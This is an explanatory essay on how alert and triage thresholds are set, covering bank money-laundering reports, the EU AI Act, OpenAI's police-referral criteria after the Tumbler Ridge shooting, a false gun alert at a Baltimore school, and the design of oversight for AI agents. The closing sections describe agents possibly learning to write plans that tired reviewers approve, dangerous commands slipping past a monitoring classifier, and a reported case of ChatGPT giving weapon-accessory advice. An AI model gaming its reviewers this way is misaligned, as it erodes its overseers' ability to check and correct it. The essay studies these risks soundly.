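Jeffrey's division of labour is a good way to design a triage filter. The model maker supplies calibrated probabilities, and the owner applies her own cost ratio, as Elkan recommended. She cannot do this if the filter outputs only yes or no. Douglas's objection still applies to the labels that the model learns from. Turan's cautious simulated reviewer labelled 64% of an agent's actions risky, while his pragmatic one labelled only 30% risky. Two models, each trained on one of these sets of labels, could both be perfectly calibrated to their own labels and still give different probabilities for the same action.

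The threshold depends on somebody's values, but that doesn't settle whose values it should depend on. The person who chooses it may bear little of the harm from misses or false alarms.

### When only misses are punished

People who set a threshold to minimise their own losses may choose one that is bad for everyone else. Economists have studied this problem in banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. In the United States, the reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

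American banks can pay large penalties for misses. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. A needless report takes little more than staff time. The law protects banks from lawsuits over their reports and forbids them to tell customers about them.

Előd Takáts modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. In a simplified version of his model, a bank reports a transaction when

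chance of money laundering > cost of a report / (chance that a miss comes to light × fine)

Suppose a report of suspected money laundering costs a bank $500, and a missed case has a 5% chance of coming to light. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports anything with more than a 1% chance of being money laundering. With a fine of $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

Investigators then receive more reports but may learn less from them. The next table uses the worked example of 10,000 items, 100 of which are now money laundering. In this example, investigators can examine 200 reports and have to choose them at random.

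| Bank's threshold | Reports | Real cases reported | Real cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 172 | 73 | 73 |
| Medium | 585 | 90 | 31 |
| Low | 1,562 | 97 | 12 |
| Reports everything | 10,000 | 100 | 2 |

The bank's own miss rate falls in every row while the number of criminals caught also falls. If the bank reports everything, investigators know no more about which transactions are suspicious than if it had reported nothing. They would do better if they could rank the reports, but a bank knows things about its customers that are hard to convey in a report.

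Abolishing fines would leave banks with little reason to look for money laundering. Takáts instead suggests lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example with the $10 million fine, a fee of $4,500 would bring the bank's threshold back up to 1%. The fee would also apply to correct reports, so too high a fee would discourage those as well.

Banks sent about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement typically followed up on about 4% of reports. Investigators may also have used some of the other 96%, because they can search the database without contacting the bank.

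In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance intended to reduce low-value reports. It explains that banks needn't report transactions just because they are close to $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash transactions. Banks also don't have to document every decision not to report, which makes not reporting less work and should raise their thresholds slightly. But the guidance left the fines for misses in place, so the incentive Takáts described remains.

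A company that sells gun detectors to schools has a reason to accept more false alarms, because it could lose its customers after one missed gun, while the schools and the police deal with most of the false alarms. Pressure can also favor fewer false alarms, as it did before Meta's change in 2025, when many of the complaints were about wrongful removals.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications or triages emergency patients, but not an ordinary email assistant. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and override it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

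The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions, but it sets no maximum for misses or false alarms. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't limit how many flags each reviewer receives, so a hospital could send a well-trained reviewer more flags than she can examine.

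These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as filters for job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for AI software that reorders radiologists' work. The software may alert a specialist to an urgent scan, but it must not remove any scan from the queue or mark a location on the image. Radiologists still read every scan in the usual way, so a patient whose urgent scan is missed by the software should wait no longer than they would have without it. That protection weakens if prioritizing flagged scans makes the others wait longer than before.

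The FDA's regulation requires makers to test their software and disclose the results, but sets no minimum sensitivity. The first product in the category, a stroke detector from Viz.ai, had a goal of at least 80% sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of no more than 20%, and later makers have often used the same goal. If 5% of scans show a stroke and a product only just meets that goal, about 17% of the scans it flags would show a stroke.

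Some rules do limit error rates. The US Transportation Security Administration certifies machines that search luggage for explosives. Each machine must reach a minimum detection rate without exceeding a maximum false-alarm rate. The exact figures are secret. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule | Main requirement | Fixes an error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Trained human overseers and declared accuracy | No |
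| FDA rule for radiology triage | Testing, and every scan stays in the queue | No, though makers often use 80% goals |
| EU Digital Services Act | Published indicators of moderation errors | No |
| EU rules for airport officers | Retraining after a low hit rate on planted images | Yes, for misses |
| US certification of explosives detectors | Minimum detection and maximum false alarms | Yes, for both |

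The last two rules work because an authority can use test items whose correct answers it knows. This is harder for threats of violence in private conversations, because even experts may disagree about which threats are serious. But a process rule can leave the balance between misses and false alarms entirely to the company. The company could comply by appointing overseers and writing documents even if its filter missed half the cases that mattered.

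### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school. She then killed herself (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The main facts about the account come from a letter that OpenAI's vice-president for global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. The reviewers banned it for breaking the usage policy, but they didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required before contacting the police.

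*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson has sued OpenAI in another case, so it isn't a neutral source, but its account is consistent with the letter.

OpenAI's system had two thresholds, one for showing an account to a reviewer and one for telling the police. The account met the first but not the second, so a more sensitive automated filter would have made no difference. OpenAI banned the account, but the user had a second one, which the company discovered only after police had released her name.

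By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. O'Leary explained that a user might pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a means or a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She dated the work on them to "several months ago", so the company had probably begun the change before the shooting. If so, it hadn't applied the new criteria to every account it had already banned.

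Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Rechecking flagged messages is much easier than searching for unknown misses, because OpenAI already has a list of them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still gives "imminent and credible risk" as the standard for telling the police. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* shows that the company described its threshold in almost the same words just after the shooting. A threshold written in words can therefore change a lot in practice while its wording stays nearly the same.

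### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or were mistaken. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports the same total and adds that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence.

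OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child abuse material to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 300 times as many reports per quarter as it made about threats of violence. American law requires the child abuse reports, while OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat. One kind of content may also be much more common than the other, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI reports too few threats.

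OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. In one, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested in June, and the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is right, but otherwise it was a false alarm that put an innocent man in custody.

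Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them will carry out a serious attack this year after writing about it. A filter that catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 would flag 40 attackers and about 50,000 other people. About one flag in 1,250 would be correct. If reviewers could narrow those flags to 800 referrals a year, roughly OpenAI's current rate, without losing any of the 40 attackers, one referral in 20 would be correct.

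OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing the outcomes of its referrals. Outcome figures would be the most useful, because the number of referrals can rise with either better detection or more false alarms.

### Who should decide when to call the police?

Canadian politicians put strong pressure on OpenAI to report more. Ministers threatened to legislate if it didn't quickly improve its safety procedures (Reuters, *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures*, 2026). By July, British Columbia was planning legal action over its failure to notify police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). A company in this position has reason to act like a bank in Takáts's model, because it could face huge costs for a miss, while someone it reports needlessly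 may never find out which company contacted the police.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, and asked for a national minimum. A shared standard would at least stop a company from saving money or attracting users by reporting less than its competitors.

Critics of mandatory reporting worry about its effect on other chatbot users. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warns that holding companies liable for not reporting private conversations creates its own risks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale. It also considers police reports a last resort that comes too late to replace safer design.

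The federal government has so far proposed requiring disclosure and leaving the threshold to companies. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would make chatbot operators tell a new regulator what criteria they use for notifying police, if they have any, and how many notifications they made. Operators would have to leave the circumstances of each notification out of the public version. Fines for breaking the proposed law could reach 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys.

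The bill does prescribe a milder response. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The cost rule supports this intermediate step. Interrupting a novelist who is writing a murder scene does much less harm than sending police to her home, so the threshold for an interruption can be far lower.

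### The gun alert at a Maryland school

In October 2025, an AI system made by Omnilert mistook a 16-year-old's empty Doritos bag for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had eaten the chips after football practice and put the bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, The Banner reported.

Here too, a person checked the filter's flag, and this time the check was correct. School safety officials quickly determined that there was no weapon, according to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. But the principal didn't know that they had cancelled the alert, and her report led to the police response, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. District records cited by Particle News, a news aggregator, show that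 the alert came at 7:04 p.m., staff cancelled it by 7:06, the principal reported it at 7:17 and police arrived at about 7:23. If those times are right, the school had 11 minutes to tell her about the cancellation before she made her report.

The software was monitoring more than 7,000 cameras. Even if each camera produced one false alarm every ten years, the district would get about two a day. Human checks are therefore essential, and they make a low threshold reasonable as long as a false alarm takes only a minute of someone's time.

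A false alarm does more harm on average if the check sometimes fails. Suppose one cancelled alert in 500 still brings armed police, and people consider that as bad as 10,000 minutes of checking. The average harm from a false alarm is then equivalent to 21 minutes of checking instead of one, so the best threshold is up to 21 times as high. The school could also make the check more reliable, which would reduce the harm without missing more guns.

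The district chose that approach. It retrained administrators and police partners and reminded school officers of the procedures for after-hours alerts, according to The Banner. The student is Black, and his family and others suspected racial bias. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the state's inspector general for education rejected that explanation. One false alarm can't show whether the software makes more mistakes about Black students. That would require comparing false-alarm rates across many students.

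### What the two cases can't show

Taken alone, Tumbler Ridge suggests that companies should report more, and Kenwood suggests that they should alert the police less often. Both cases became famous because of the harm that followed, so they don't show how often such errors happen. The same product can also make both kinds of error. Omnilert's software, which raised the false alarm at Kenwood, failed to detect the gun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras.

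Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer. To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, someone would need to know how many accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and what their users did next. If there were 1,000 such accounts and one user became a killer, reporting all of them would make sense to anyone who thinks a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio if a false alarm meant a short visit from a police officer, but fewer would if it meant 54 days in custody or a gun pointed at a teenager.

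That calculation assumes a report would have prevented the attack, and nobody knows whether it would have. If police could stop only one attack in ten, the ratio would have to be ten times as high. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, how the shooter got her weapons and whether state systems failed, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

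Information about the shooting is still emerging. In October 2026, American authorities charged a Washington resident with helping to coordinate it (Joveski, 2026, *U.S. resident charged with helping coordinate Tumbler Ridge shooting*), so the police might have had other ways to discover the plan. In November, a magazine investigation alleged that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that is true, part of the failure lay in the chatbot's answers, which no change to the threshold for reporting to the police would have fixed.

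### Two answers to overloaded reviewers

Companies that use AI agents face a similar choice because their own reviewers can't examine everything the agents do. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, a company needs 21 full-time reviewers to answer them.

Anthropic's approach is to automate more of the decisions. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code after the mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than professional testers did. On this view, routine approval prompts take up people's time and give them a false sense of safety, and users should instead set the limits and handle the few cases the filter can't resolve.

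Mitchell and colleagues agree that current approval prompts work badly, but conclude instead that developers should redesign agents around the limits of human attention and treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails.

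AI agents may make human oversight worse. The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own job. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, so she may rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people approve, which would increase approvals while lowering the quality of oversight.

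Mitchell and colleagues collect many possible remedies:

- Before she sees the agent's recommendation, the reviewer records her own view.
- The agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together.
- Managers plant known errors and give a reviewer a break, a different task or retraining if she misses them.
- People regularly do the underlying work without AI so that they keep their skills.
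- The person who approves an action is not someone who benefits from its approval.

The evidence is stronger for the problem than for these remedies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish centres, when working without AI, detected adenomas in 28% of colonoscopy patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. This fits the claim that skills fade, although the study wasn't randomised and the patients may have differed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early brain-activity measurements from people who wrote essays with AI, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. They didn't test their remedies in combination on people who supervise agents.

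They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI and that existing rules require oversight now.

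The remedies have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Users may dislike systems that slow them down, and a manager could use data on reviewers' attention to judge their job performance. Extra steps also take time. If a reviewer spends twice as long on each flag because she records her own view first, she can examine only half as many.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They divide oversight into steering an agent, monitoring its work as it happens and checking the work afterwards, so approving individual actions is only one way to supervise an agent.

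The two views overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for properties that need no human judgement, and limits within which an agent can act without asking. Anthropic still returns users to manual approval after repeated blocks. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a better design could improve human reviewers.

Anthropic's testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier allowed. If better-designed prompts helped people catch half of them, the share of dangerous commands blocked would rise from 89% to about 94%. But reviewers would have to find those commands among all the harmless ones the classifier allowed, and people are worst at searches like this, where the targets are rare. A company could test the new design by randomly assigning developers to ordinary prompts, redesigned prompts or auto mode. It would plant the same harmless-looking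 but dangerous commands in each group's work and measure how much time each group spent on reviews.
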